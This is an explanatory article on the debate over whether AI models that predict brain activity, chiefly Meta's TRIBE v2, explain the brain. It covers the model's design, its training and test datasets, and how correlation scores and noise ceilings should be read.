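# Do AI models that predict brain activity explain the brain? The neuroscientists' debate after TRIBE v2

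## The dispute of November 2026 and the background it needs

A brain foundation model is a large artificial neural network trained on recordings of brain activity to predict how a brain will respond to a film, sound or sentence that was not in the training data. The first such models include a 2025 model of the mouse visual cortex and a 2026 model of the human brain. Their builders often call them digital twins. Neuroscientists disagree about whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps explain it.

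On 11 November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate as a Dual Perspectives article. The debaters are Bing Wen Brunton, of the biology department at the University of Washington, who also publishes as Bingni W. Brunton, and Patrick Mineault, who worked at the Amaranth Foundation when he, Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues wrote *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024). Natalia Mesa covered the exchange the same day in *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), for the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. By Mesa's account, Brunton and Mineault differ over whether a model that correctly predicts brain activity brings anyone closer to explaining the brain, and whether an explanation has to include the body. They planned to return to both questions at a live session on 15 November, during the annual meeting of the Society for Neuroscience in Washington, D.C.

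It is possible to predict something without explaining it. Londoners had useful tables of the tides at London Bridge centuries before Newton traced tides to the pull of the moon and sun. The dispute is partly about whether brain models resemble those tables or whether researchers can also learn from studying how the models work. The question about the body is separate, because a neuroscientist could think that prediction leads to explanation and still hold that a model with no limbs, muscles or senses of its own leaves out too much of what a brain is for.

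### The bet on more data

The debate has some urgency because several teams are spending, by The Transmitter's account, tens of millions of dollars between them in the hope that the recipe behind large language models will work for brains too. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, identify that recipe as generative pretraining, in which a network learns from vast amounts of text without human supervision. In the usual version, the network guesses the next word, compares its guess with the actual word, and adjusts itself to do slightly better next time. Because nobody has to label the text, the supply of training material is enormous, and language models kept improving as their builders added text and computing power. The teams are betting that models trained on brain recordings will improve in the same way.

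There is some evidence for this. Meta found that the accuracy of Brain2Qwerty v2, its system for recovering sentences from brain signals recorded outside the skull, improved log-linearly with the amount of data, meaning that each doubling of the data produced about the same gain. That is encouraging, but each further gain of the same size requires twice as much data as the last, and brain recordings are far harder to get than text. The finding also concerns only accuracy, and nobody in the debate denies that more data can improve that.

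The organisations Mesa names include Meta, Neuralink and Stanford University. On 26 March 2026, Meta released TRIBE v2, a model of human brain responses to sights, sounds and language. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presented it as a way to test theories without recruiting volunteers for every experiment. Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, reported that Neuralink, the brain-implant company Elon Musk founded, had gathered more than 50,000 hours of neural activity from participants in its clinical trials. Stanford's plan is the most ambitious of the three as a model of the human brain, but it is easier to judge after an explanation of the measurements and the models.

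### What a scanner records and what a model predicts

Most of the human data in this debate comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). An fMRI scanner uses changes in blood oxygenation as an indicator of brain activity, as Milena Kaestner, who directs a shared imaging laboratory at Stanford, explains in Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *A brain-imaging ‘Goldilocks’*. The scanner does not detect the firing of neurons. When the neurons in a patch of brain become more active, nearby vessels deliver more oxygen than the neurons use. Haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood, has different magnetic properties with and without oxygen, and the scanner detects the difference.

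Because the measurement is indirect, it blurs brain activity in both time and space. A neuron's electrical impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second, but the blood response starts a second or two later, peaks after roughly five seconds and takes several more to fade. Someone listening to a story hears about a dozen words before the response to the first has peaked, so the responses to neighbouring words overlap. The scanner also divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, typically two or three millimetres on a side, and returns one number per voxel at each moment. Each number pools the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. Researchers often project the readings onto a modelled surface of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and a point on that surface is called a vertex.

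An encoding model predicts the brain's response to a stimulus. To build one, researchers play films or speech to people in a scanner and record the response at every voxel. They turn the stimulus into numbers, which might represent how loud the sound is at each moment, whether a face is on the screen, or what a language model computes internally when it processes the same words. A fitting procedure finds the weights that best convert those numbers into the recorded responses. The researchers then test the model on stimuli left out of the fitting by comparing its predictions with the measured responses. A decoding model instead uses brain activity to predict what the person saw, heard or did. Brain2Qwerty v2 is a decoder, and Meta reports that it gets 61% of words right.

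For about a decade, the best inputs for encoding models have come from AI systems that were not trained on brain data. Daniel Yamins, a Stanford psychologist and computer scientist, told Weiler in *Building AI simulations of the human brain* that networks built to recognise objects, sounds or language predict activity surprisingly well in the brain areas that do the same jobs. He explains this as a kind of convergent evolution. If a hard task has few workable solutions, a network that masters it will probably arrive at one similar to the brain's. However, he declined to say that the network and the brain perform the same computation, because researchers disagree about what "the same" would mean here.

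A foundation model is a network that developers train once on a large, varied body of data and then reuse for tasks they did not train it for. ChatGPT runs on one. To make a foundation model of the brain, researchers train on the brain recordings themselves, pooled from many people or animals, hoping the model will also work for individuals and stimuli that were not in the training data. Yamins said nobody did this from the start because there was nowhere near enough data.

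He also described how the switch changes what a match with the brain can explain. When a network trained only to recognise objects ends up resembling the visual system, the match suggests a theory that the visual system is the way it is because it, too, had to recognise objects. A network trained directly on brain recordings should fit them better, but its fit doesn't suggest a theory of this kind, because it was trained to match the brain. Yamins, who is one of the people building these models, called this a move from a theoretical science to an empirical one and presented it as progress.

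"Digital twin" is a looser term than the others. In engineering it usually means a model of one particular machine, such as a jet engine, that operators update with readings from that machine. Brain modellers use it for a model that can stand in for a brain, or part of one, in experiments. Meta applies it to TRIBE v2. Yamins said the digital brain he has in mind would capture only some of the ways brains in general process sights and sounds, and would not copy any individual or have a personality.

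### Three families of model

The models in the debate differ in what goes in, what comes out and how much biology lies between.

TRIBE v2 is one of the models that predict human fMRI responses from a stimulus. These models cover the whole brain and anything a person can watch or hear in a scanner, but they are limited by fMRI's low temporal and spatial resolution and do not represent individual neurons.

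Neural population models are finer and narrower. They are trained on the activity of many individual neurons, usually in animals, because recording at that scale generally requires surgery. The best-known example comes from MICrONS, a consortium that mapped part of the mouse's visual cortex. Eric Wang and colleagues in the consortium published the model in *Nature* in April 2025. According to The Transmitter, they trained it on about 135,000 neurons, recorded with calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow under a microscope. The mice were watching action films, including *Mad Max*. The model predicts responses to new kinds of stimulus, works for mice outside the training set, and links what neurons do to how they are wired. One of its makers, Andreas Tolias, now leads a larger effort at Stanford. Stanford's *The Enigma Project* describes networks of about a billion parameters (the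 adjustable numbers inside a network) that learn from neural activity, visual input and the animal's behaviour together.

Two mice do not have matching sets of neurons, and an experimenter records a different sample in each, so it is not obvious that pooling neurons across animals should work. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* offers a reason why it does. Collective patterns of activity describe well what a population of neurons does, and researchers can recover the same patterns from entirely different subsets of the neurons. The patterns also recur across individuals, so a network trained on enough animals can learn what they share. The case is weaker across tasks, because although related tasks often produce similar patterns, neuroscientists cannot tell in advance when they will.

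The remaining family joins a simulated nervous system to a simulated body. It starts from embodiment, which The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* defines as the idea that the body inescapably shapes what the brain does. In these models, simulated neurons drive muscles that move limbs in a simulated physical world, and the movement changes what the simulated senses pick up next. Engineers call this a closed loop. TRIBE v2 is open by comparison, because the predictions it makes from a film don't affect what it receives. CATNIP Lab's *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* calls for closed-loop models organised around a controller that pursues goals, with inner parts that correspond to identifiable pieces of biology. That last requirement separates them most sharply from the other two families, whose builders generally let training determine what the inner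 parts do.

### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced its project on 2 November 2026, nine days before the debate appeared. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team wants to spend five years collecting about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people and training a foundation model on it. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife Mary are funding the work, with further money from the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai. Stanford would not disclose the sum, so we can't tell how much of the tens of millions is going to this project.

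Stanford's plan comes to about 140 hours per person, whereas TRIBE v2 was trained on more than 1,000 hours of fMRI spread over more than 700 volunteers, or around an hour and a half each on average. Stanford will use two instruments. One is an fMRI scanner with a 7-tesla magnet, more than twice the strength of the usual research machine, which resolves activity to about a millimetre. The other is a wearable helmet for magnetoencephalography (MEG), which picks up the faint magnetic fields that currents in neurons produce outside the head. Chan (2026) explains in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* that the helmet follows activity from one millisecond to the next but has trouble locating it, while the scanner locates activity well but has trouble following its timing.

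The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out ten rounds of data collection, each meant to add a domain of mental function to the model. In the first round, participants watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced, once in the scanner and once in the helmet. The team will work out how accuracy grows with data, then test the model on conditions it has not seen, on other laboratories' datasets and against simpler models. The team promises to share the data, code and models with researchers everywhere.

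The boldest part of the plan is what the institute calls the super-resolution modeling hypothesis. The team proposes that a model required to match the scanner's spatial detail, the helmet's timing and the participants' behaviour all at once will produce a finer picture of brain activity than either instrument can, close to what electrodes inside the skull would show. This may be true of some features of brain activity, but a cubic millimetre of cortex holds tens of thousands of neurons, and many different firing patterns among them would look the same from outside the head. Agreement with the scanner and the helmet can't show which pattern is real. Only recordings from inside the skull could, and those would have to come from the other laboratories' datasets.

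The Transmitter noted at the launch that questions remained about the project's scientific utility and feasibility. Recording 14,000 hours in five years would take about 54 hours a week without a break, and Chan reported that on 11 November the team was still waiting for an ethics board's permission to recruit participants. The hopes for the project's usefulness are largely medical. Yamins wants to use a model to find where to intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one. He gave Weiler the example of transcranial magnetic stimulation, a depression treatment that sends magnetic pulses into the brain. Doctors do not yet know how best to aim it. The first round of data collection includes no such stimulation. A model trained on people who watch, listen and remember would have to predict the effects of interfering with the brain directly, and its accuracy on films would not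 show whether it could. Asked whether a model trained on enough brain data would generalise to any situation, Yamins called that the ideal and said it "remains to be seen."

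## How TRIBE v2 predicts brain activity from film, sound and text

Neuroscientists have usually studied one ability at a time, with some mapping the brain's response to motion and others its response to faces or written words. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) argue that the results are hard to fit into one account of how the brain represents the world. Jean-Rémi King, one of the eight researchers at Meta who built TRIBE v2, told IBM that it is an attempt to fix this by training a single model across the senses and many conditions.

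They set four criteria for a foundation model of the brain. *Integration* means that one model covers the whole brain in many kinds of experiment. *Performance* means that it predicts at least as well as the specialised methods it would replace. *Generalization* means that it predicts correctly, without retraining, for conditions absent from its training data (zero-shot prediction). Researchers could then test an experiment on the model's predicted responses before paying for scanner time. *Interpretability* means that researchers can examine how the model works to learn how the brain organises its functions. Only interpretability concerns explanation, and a model that nobody understands could meet the other three criteria.

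### Turning a film clip into features

Four of the people in the training data watched dozens of hours of the sitcom *Friends*. For a hundred seconds of the show, TRIBE v2 receives the picture, the soundtrack and a transcript that gives the time of every word. Each input goes to a different AI network that was already trained for another purpose, without brain scans. The weights of these networks are frozen, meaning that they don't change when TRIBE v2 is trained.

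TRIBE v2 processes the picture with V-JEPA 2, a network that learned from unlabelled video by predicting missing portions of it. Twice a second, V-JEPA 2 receives 64 frames from the preceding four seconds. It represents each patch of the picture separately, but d'Ascoli and colleagues average over all the patches because the data would otherwise be too large to handle. This discards information about where things are in the picture, which they expected to hurt predictions in the early visual areas, where neighbouring patches of cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) aims to measure how much the averaging hurts these predictions. According to the paper, responses to motion should survive the averaging because they do not depend on position.

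Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0, a model trained on unlabelled speech, processes the soundtrack in chunks of up to 60 seconds. It produces 50 sets of features per second, which the researchers reduce to two per second to match the video. It processes each chunk in both directions, so its features for one moment also contain information about later sounds.

The transcript goes to Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta language model with about three billion parameters. For each word, Llama receives the previous 1,024 words as context, roughly seven minutes of speech. The researchers take Llama's internal representation of each word and add together those that fall in the same half-second. This input is called "text", although the viewers heard the words.

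All three networks process their input in a stack of layers, and the later layers usually hold more abstract information. d'Ascoli and colleagues divide the layers into groups and average within each group, aiming to keep both low-level and high-level information. However, the released model's configuration file, which a developer posted with converted weights under the title *Add model card, safetensors weights, config, build_args and fsaverage5 mesh*, specifies two groups that cover the third and fourth quarters of each stack. The lower half of every network is therefore unused. The file also lists more features than the paper does for text (3,072 against 2,048) and video (1,408 against 1,280), so it is probably the better starting point for rebuilding the model.

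### From features to predicted responses

The rest of the model is trained on brain recordings. A small layer for each input compresses its features to 384 numbers, and the model joins the three sets end to end. The scene from *Friends* is now 200 lists of 1,152 numbers, one for each half-second.

These lists enter a transformer, the kind of network that also underlies large language models. It has eight layers, each with eight "attention heads" that mix information between different moments in the hundred-second window. The set-up of a joke can therefore affect the numbers for the punchline half a minute later. In the released configuration, the prediction for one second of brain activity can also draw on what happens later in the film. This is no problem for a model whose only task is to predict, but a viewer's brain cannot use events it has not yet seen, so the transformer's steps do not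 simulate what the brain does as the scene unfolds.

After the transformer, the model averages the lists down to one per second, the rate to which the researchers resample all the brain recordings. They also shift the recordings by five seconds to allow for the delay in the blood response. To predict brain activity from second 0 to second 100, the model receives the film from second −5 to second 95. The shift is the same for every person and every part of the brain, but real delays vary, so the transformer has to correct for the differences.

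The output stage is simple. For person *s* and vertex *v*, the predicted response at second *t* is

*ŷ*(*s*, *v*, *t*) = **w**(*s*, *v*) · **h**(*t*) + *b*(*s*, *v*)

Here **h**(*t*) is the list of numbers that the shared part of the model produces for that second, **w**(*s*, *v*) is a list of weights of the same length, and *b*(*s*, *v*) is a constant. The model multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results for each of 20,484 vertices on a standard cortical surface. A version for the regions beneath the cortex predicts 8,802 voxels, each two millimetres across. The paper also describes a learned label for each person at the transformer's input, but the released configuration switches it off, so only **w** and *b* differ from person to person.

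Training adjusts the weights to reduce the mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and measured responses. The researchers run through the data up to 15 times and stop early if predictions for held-out films and stories no longer improve.

TRIBE v2 is also trained with each of its three inputs blanked at random, with a probability of 0.3, though at least one always remains. This prepares the model for podcasts and silent films. *RABBiT* (2026), which presents a rival model of responses to speech, used this feature to compare the two models on stories that people had only listened to, giving TRIBE v2 zeros in place of a picture.

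Over a scanning session, the fMRI signal drifts slowly for reasons that have little to do with the film. Because TRIBE v2 works with a long window, it could use this drift to score well in areas that are otherwise hard to predict. d'Ascoli and colleagues noticed this in two of the datasets and removed the drift from all of them when preparing the recordings. This lowered the scores but made them a better measure of how well the model predicts responses to the stimulus.

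### Predicting for a particular person or an average one

An output layer fitted to one viewer of *Friends* is of little use for predicting anyone else's brain activity. To make predictions for new people, the researchers added a shared layer. In a random tenth of the training cases, the model uses this layer instead of the person's own, so the shared layer learns to give a response typical of the whole group. The converted release contains only one "average subject", so running a film through it gives a prediction for a typical viewer. Most of the experiments that researchers have run on the model also predict a typical viewer's response. Without further training, Meta's "digital twin" is closer to a group average than to a copy of any one person.

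Fine-tuning can bring the model's predictions closer to an individual's brain activity. For each new person, d'Ascoli and colleagues trained the model for one more pass on half of the available recordings, at most an hour, updating everything except the frozen networks. Since a full output layer for each of several hundred people would have taken too much memory, they split the average layer into two smaller tables of weights. Everyone shares one table, and each person gets their own copy of the other, which has 128 weights per vertex instead of 1,152. The fine-tuned versions predicted their subjects' brain activity better than the average version did in all the datasets.

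### Training on 25 people and testing on 695

The abstract of the TRIBE v2 paper mentions over 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people. These figures include the test data, which make up more than half of the hours and nearly all of the people. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (Benchetrit, Careil and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, mistakenly describes TRIBE v2 as trained on all of it.

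| Dataset | Use | What people saw or heard | People | Hours of fMRI | Hours per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtois NeuroMod | Training | *Friends* and four films | 4 | 268.7 | 67 |
| LeBel 2023 | Training | Spoken stories from *The Moth* | 8 | 85.8 | 11 |
| BOLD Moments | Training | Three-second clips with sound but no speech | 10 | 61.9 | 6 |
| Wen 2017 | Training | Short silent clips | 3 | 35.2 | 12 |
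| **All training data** | | | **25** | **451.6** | **18** |
| Le Petit Prince | Testing | *The Little Prince*, read aloud | 112 | 180.2 | 1.6 |
| Human Connectome Project | Testing | Films, in a 7-tesla scanner | 176 | 178.7 | 1.0 |
| Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database | Testing | One of ten full-length films | 86 | 160.6 | 1.9 |
| Narratives | Testing | Spoken stories | 321 | 146.6 | 0.5 |
| **All testing data** | | | **695** | **666.1** | **1.0** |

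The configuration file supports the smaller number, since it lists 25 training subjects. The Brain Encoding Response Generator, a separate collection of encoding models, also supports it, because its entry for TRIBE v2 names only the four training datasets. The people in the training data spent an average of 18 hours each in the scanner, while the headline figures suggest an hour and a half. Stanford's plan would provide about 31 times as much training data.

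d'Ascoli and colleagues call the training data "deep" and the testing data "wide". A deep dataset has many hours from a few people, and a wide one has an hour or so from each of many. They trained on deep data because earlier work had found that it gives better predictions. They kept the wide data for testing because it takes many people to get a reliable average response, and the average is what the model predicts for strangers. The fine-tuning experiment is an exception, since it did use part of the wide data for training.

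Courtois NeuroMod accounts for about 60% of the training hours and is the only training dataset in which people saw a picture and heard speech at the same time. Anything TRIBE v2 learned from brain data about combining the two therefore came from four people, who were mostly watching one American sitcom. This makes the wide datasets an important check, particularly the two in which people watched films with dialogue.

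### Removing the picture, the sound or the words

To find out what each input contributes, d'Ascoli and colleagues retrained TRIBE v2 for the *Friends* viewers with only some of the three inputs. They compared the versions by prediction score, the correlation between predicted and measured responses. Video alone gave the highest average score, followed by audio and then text. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) reports scores from the same test on the first version of the model. Video alone scored 0.25, audio 0.24 and text 0.22. Text and video together reached 0.30, and adding audio raised the score only to 0.31, probably because the transcript already covers much of what matters in the soundtrack.

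The results differ widely between brain regions. In TRIBE v2, audio is the best single predictor of activity around the auditory cortex. Video is best in the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, and in parts of the parietal lobe above it. Text is best in the language areas and in large parts of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Combining the inputs helps most around the junction of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes, where the full model scores up to 50% higher than the best single-input version. The gain is smaller in the prefrontal cortex.

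This is roughly what a neuroscientist would expect, as d'Ascoli and colleagues point out. They also treat the mixture of inputs that predicts a region's activity as a measure of how much the region integrates the senses. That is harder to accept, because if half of the neurons at a single vertex responded only to sights and the other half only to sounds, the full model would predict the vertex's activity better than either single-input version, even though no neuron combined sight and sound.

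The three inputs also differ in how much time they cover. Llama receives about seven minutes of dialogue, whereas V-JEPA 2 receives four seconds of video. Text may predict activity in the prefrontal cortex well because that region processes meaning, or because the region follows the story over minutes and only the text input covers that much time. The 2025 tests give some support to the second explanation. The scores of a text-only version kept rising as the researchers lengthened its context to 1,024 words. Giving all three inputs the same span of time would help separate the two explanations.

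The eight regions beneath the cortex include the lateral ventricles, cavities that are filled with fluid and contain no neurons. Yet d'Ascoli and colleagues report that text and audio jointly predict the signal in parts of them. The signal may spill over from neighboring tissue, or it may come from changes in breathing and pulse as the story becomes more exciting. In either case, correctly predicting the fMRI signal at a point in the brain does not guarantee that neurons there are responding.

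### The first TRIBE and the Algonauts challenge

The first TRIBE was Meta's entry for the 2025 Algonauts challenge, a competition to predict the brain responses of four people watching films. The organisers supplied the Courtois NeuroMod recordings for training and kept back the responses to other material. In the opening phase, teams predicted responses to a further season of *Friends*. The final ranking depended on films chosen to be unlike the training data, including a cartoon, a wildlife documentary and a silent Charlie Chaplin film. TRIBE came first among 263 teams.

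It won with much the same design as its successor, including the same three frozen networks and an eight-layer transformer. The entry combined the predictions of 1,000 separately trained copies of the model, giving each copy more weight in the parts of the brain it predicted better. It scored 0.2146, compared with 0.2096 for the runner-up and 0.2055 for the fifth-place team.

d'Ascoli and colleagues drew a philosophical conclusion from the win. They wrote in 2025 that "epistemology is ordered", by which they meant that scientific insights are most legitimate when they come from the model that predicts best. On that view, first place gives scientific credit to TRIBE's whole approach. But the margin over the runner-up was only 0.005, and the models behind it were not all built alike. The leading entries listed in *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners* (2025) include one made of recurrent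 networks, an older design that processes a sequence step by step. It came third with 0.2094. If two models with different inner workings predict almost equally well, their scores are a weak reason to believe one account of the brain over the other.

TRIBE v2 differs from the first version mainly in scope. The earlier model predicted one value for each of 1,000 large patches of cortex and nothing for the regions beneath it. It was trained on four people who all watched the same things, and it could not make predictions for anyone else. The new model covers about 20 times as many points on the cortex, or 29 times as many in total with the voxels beneath it. Meta advertises a 70-fold increase in resolution over "similar models". The new model was trained on 25 people in four kinds of experiment, and its average-viewer layer allowed the researchers to test it on 695 people who were not in the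 training data. They also tested it on the brief, controlled stimuli of laboratory experiments, which they had not done with the first TRIBE. They acknowledge that it still treats the brain as a passive observer.

### What the model learned from brains

Most of TRIBE v2's parameters were trained on data other than brain recordings. V-JEPA 2, Wav2Vec-BERT and Llama had already learned from video, speech and text to tell a face from a landscape or a question from an answer. From the brain recordings, TRIBE v2 learned to compress the features from these models, mix them over time and convert the result into a response at each vertex. The released file of trained weights is about 709 megabytes, or some 177 million parameters at the usual four bytes each. Llama alone has about 17 times as many. Extracting the features took 128 graphics processors a full day, but training on the recordings took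 less than a day on one.

In the 2025 tests, removing the transformer lowered the first TRIBE's score from 0.31 to 0.23, which gives a rough idea of how much the transformer contributes. The model kept about three quarters of its score with little more than the borrowed features and a fitted conversion to brain responses. The remaining quarter may overstate what the transformer learned about the brain, since part of its job is to combine information over time. For TRIBE v2, d'Ascoli and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using a linear model that had the same frozen features and also accounted for the blood delay. TRIBE v2 scored higher than the linear model on every dataset.

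The TRIBE v2 researchers tried to meet the criterion of interpretability by analysing only the model's last step. They applied independent component analysis, which separates data into distinct underlying patterns, to the output layer for the average viewer. They set the number of patterns at five, and each resembled the map of a known network: the primary auditory cortex, the language network, the areas that respond to motion, the visual system and the default mode network, which is most active when the mind wanders. This is a reasonable check that the output layer groups the parts of the cortex sensibly. However, neuroscientists can find such networks in brain recordings without a model of this kind, as Damoiseaux and colleagues did in 2006 with people lying at rest. The analysis also leaves out the transformer and the frozen networks, where most of the computation happens.

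Nothing in these parts of TRIBE v2 corresponds to a piece of biology. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) reviews whole-brain models in which a researcher can change how quickly a class of synapse acts and see the effect on activity across the brain. TRIBE v2 has no such setting. A researcher can change the film or the network's weights, but no weight represents a synapse or a drug's target.

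The borrowed networks also complicate Yamins's distinction between a network that comes to resemble the brain by learning a task and one that fits the brain because it was trained to. TRIBE v2 is both. If it predicts a language area well, Llama may have come to represent sentences in something like the way the brain does, just by learning to predict text. This would be evidence for a theory of what the area does. Or Llama's features may contain the relevant information in some other form, and the transformer may have learned from 450 hours of scans how to convert it. The second possibility would be just as useful for making accurate predictions, but it would explain much less about why the area responds as it does.

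## What a prediction score measures

TRIBE v2's prediction score depends on how closely the predicted responses follow the measured ones, and d'Ascoli and colleagues calculate it as a Pearson correlation. For one person and one point in the brain, let *x*(*t*) be the predicted response at second *t* of a held-out film, *y*(*t*) the measured response, and *x̄* and *ȳ* their averages over the film. The correlation is

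*r* = Σ (*x*(*t*) − *x̄*)(*y*(*t*) − *ȳ*) / √[ Σ (*x*(*t*) − *x̄*)² × Σ (*y*(*t*) − *ȳ*)² ]

where each Σ is a sum over all the seconds of the film. The top of the fraction is large when the two curves rise above their averages at the same moments and fall below them at the same moments. The bottom keeps the result between −1 and 1. A score of 1 means that the curves have exactly the same shape, and 0 means that one is no guide to the other, at least along a straight line. The size of the response drops out of the calculation. A model that predicts every peak at the right moment but at half the right height still scores 1.

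The published prediction score averages these correlations over all the people and all the parts of the brain. A model could therefore do very well in the auditory cortex and badly almost everywhere else without the score showing it.

Squaring *r* gives the share of the variance in the measured response that the prediction accounts for, after the best possible rescaling. The squares are a good deal less flattering than the correlations. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 25% of the variance, and 0.2 to only 4%. The first TRIBE scored 0.32 on the unseen season of *Friends* and 0.21 on the unfamiliar films that decided the Algonauts challenge, which comes to roughly 10% and 5%. (Squaring an average score gives a slightly low figure, because it underweights the areas that the model predicts best.)

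A neuroscientist would find these numbers less bad than they look, because the fMRI signal at any one point also varies with the viewer's breathing, small head movements, electrical noise in the scanner and thoughts unrelated to the film. No model that receives only the film could predict that variation.

### The noise ceiling

Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, divide each recording into a part that would recur if the experiment were repeated and a part that would not. Call the variance of the first part *S* (signal) and of the second *N* (noise). A perfect model would predict the signal exactly and the noise not at all. Its correlation with a single recording would be

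ceiling for one recording = √[ *S* / (*S* + *N*) ]

Averaging *n* recordings of the same film leaves the signal alone and divides the variance of the noise by *n*, so the ceiling rises:

ceiling for an average of *n* recordings = √[ *S* / (*S* + *N*/*n*) ]

Nobody can record the signal without the noise, so researchers estimate the ceiling from repeated recordings. If the same person watches a film twice, the correlation between the two recordings, *ρ*, equals *S* / (*S* + *N*) on average. The ceiling is then √*ρ* for one recording and √[2*ρ* / (1 + *ρ*)] for the average of both. If the two recordings correlate at 0.25, a perfect model would score 0.5 against either one and 0.63 against their average. It would match the first recording better than the second recording does, because the second has noise of its own.

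For the first TRIBE, d'Ascoli and colleagues estimated the ceiling from *Hidden Figures* and the nature documentary *Life*, which each of the four viewers watched twice. TRIBE's correlation averaged 0.54 of the ceiling and came close to it in the auditory and language areas. The researchers described the average as 54% of the explainable variance, but 0.54 is a ratio of correlations and must be squared to give the share of variance, which is about 29%.

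Mistakes of this kind are common. Maier and colleagues cite 2025 work by van Bree and others on researchers who treat the correlation between repetitions as the highest correlation a model could reach. It is actually the limit on the variance a model could explain. In the example above, the mistake would put the ceiling for one viewing at 0.25 instead of 0.5, which would double every model's score as a share of the ceiling. The formula in the TRIBE paper may err slightly in the other direction. It gives the ceiling for an average of two viewings, so if the scores came from single viewings, the model reached more than 54% of its true limit.

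The TRIBE v2 paper gives no noise ceiling, which makes some of its results hard to interpret. Scores are two to three times lower in the regions beneath the cortex than in the cortex, so the model accounts for a ninth to a quarter as much of the variance there. The model may be worse at predicting these regions. But they are also further from the scanner's receiving coils, which surround the head, so their signal is noisier and even a perfect model would score lower there.

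The same doubt applies to the first TRIBE's scores on unfamiliar films. It scored 0.26 on *Pulp Fiction*, 0.24 on the Japanese animation *Princess Mononoke*, 0.19 on the documentary *Planet Earth* and 0.17 on the Chaplin film. Distance from the training data, the explanation d'Ascoli and colleagues give, can't fully explain the decline, since the training data included *Life*, another BBC nature documentary, and no Japanese animation. The Chaplin film is also silent, so it gives the auditory and language areas very little to respond to, which lowers the highest score any model could reach there.

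### The comparison with a linear model

Two models tested on the same recordings are subject to the same noise, so comparing them is informative even without a noise ceiling. D'Ascoli and colleagues compared TRIBE v2 with a linear model that replaces the transformer with a weighted sum over nine successive time points. They let the linear model train for up to 30 passes through the data, twice TRIBE v2's limit, because it learned more slowly. It uses the same frozen features as TRIBE v2, which makes it a much stronger baseline than the usual linear model with hand-made features. TRIBE v2's lead over it was far too consistent to be due to chance.

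The TRIBE v2 paper credits the transformer's win over the linear model to deep nonlinear processing. But the linear model works with about nine seconds of features at a time and the transformer with a hundred, so some of the advantage may come from the longer memory. The published comparison doesn't separate the hypothesis that a brain area combines its inputs nonlinearly from the hypothesis that it keeps track of the last minute and a half. A linear model with a hundred-second window would have been a useful third comparison.

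The gains after fine-tuning are larger. After fine-tuning on at most an hour of recordings from each new person, TRIBE v2 scored two to four times as high as a linear model. But the linear model was trained only on that person's recordings, while TRIBE v2 had already trained on 450 hours from 25 other people. The ratio therefore combines the benefits of a better design and pooled data. The pooled data probably account for much of the gain, since d'Ascoli and colleagues found that even the linear model improved when they trained it on several people together. For a laboratory with one hour of scans per patient, the gain is large whatever its source, but a fourfold improvement can start from a very low base. A rise from 0.05 to 0.2, for example, would still leave 96% of the variance in the recording unexplained.

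### Better than a scan?

The claim that attracted the most attention is that TRIBE v2 predicts a group's average brain response better than most individual members' scans do, even though it was never trained on those people. In each of the four test datasets, d'Ascoli and colleagues averaged the responses of everyone who had watched or heard the same thing. They correlated the model's prediction with this average, then correlated each volunteer's scan with the average of the others. On the 7-tesla recordings from the Human Connectome Project, which have the least noise, the model's correlation was near 0.4, about twice that of the median volunteer.

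A model can predict a group's shared response to a film better than one person's scan does, because the scan is noisy, and still miss most of that response. Suppose that at some point in the cortex everybody has exactly the same response to the film, with a variance of 1, and that each person's scan adds noise with a variance of 24. The total variance of one scan is 25, so it correlates with the shared response at 1/√25 = 0.2. A model that correlates with the shared response at 0.4 does better than the scan, but it accounts for only 0.4², or 16%, of the variance in that response. The model misses the other 84%, even though none of it is noise and everyone in the group had the same response.

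With the same invented numbers, averaging 176 people, the size of the Human Connectome Project group, would reduce the noise variance from 24 to about 0.14. A perfect model would then correlate with the group average at 0.94. Averaging even a few people's scans gives a much better estimate of the shared response than a single scan does. The average of *n* people correlates with the shared response at √[*n* / (*n* + 24)], which is 0.38 for four people and 0.42 for five. In this example, the model predicts the shared response better than the average of four people's scans does, but not as well as the average of five.

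A model like this can still help a group plan a film experiment. Groups often scan a few people first to see whether a film produces a response worth studying. If a model can forecast that equally well using only some computing time, the group can try out many more films. The model can do this because it learned from many scans. Noise in one scan doesn't help predict the next, so the model tends to learn what the scans have in common. D'Ascoli and colleagues suggest using it to pilot studies, and the result supports that use much better than it supports the idea that the model has captured the response.

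The example assumes that people differ only in their noise, which is false. Maier and colleagues worked out what happens when each person mixes the same underlying signals in a different proportion. With enough people in the group, the correlation between one person and the rest comes to

(ceiling for that person's recording) × (similarity between that person's mix and the group's)

where a similarity of 1 means an identical mix. A score of 0.2 could therefore belong to someone with a very noisy scan who responds exactly like everyone else. It could equally belong to someone with a ceiling of 0.4 whose mix has a similarity of 0.5. The second person's scan contains a stable, individual response to the film that the comparison counts as an error, and that a prediction for an average viewer cannot include. By this measure, being unusual looks the same as being noisy.

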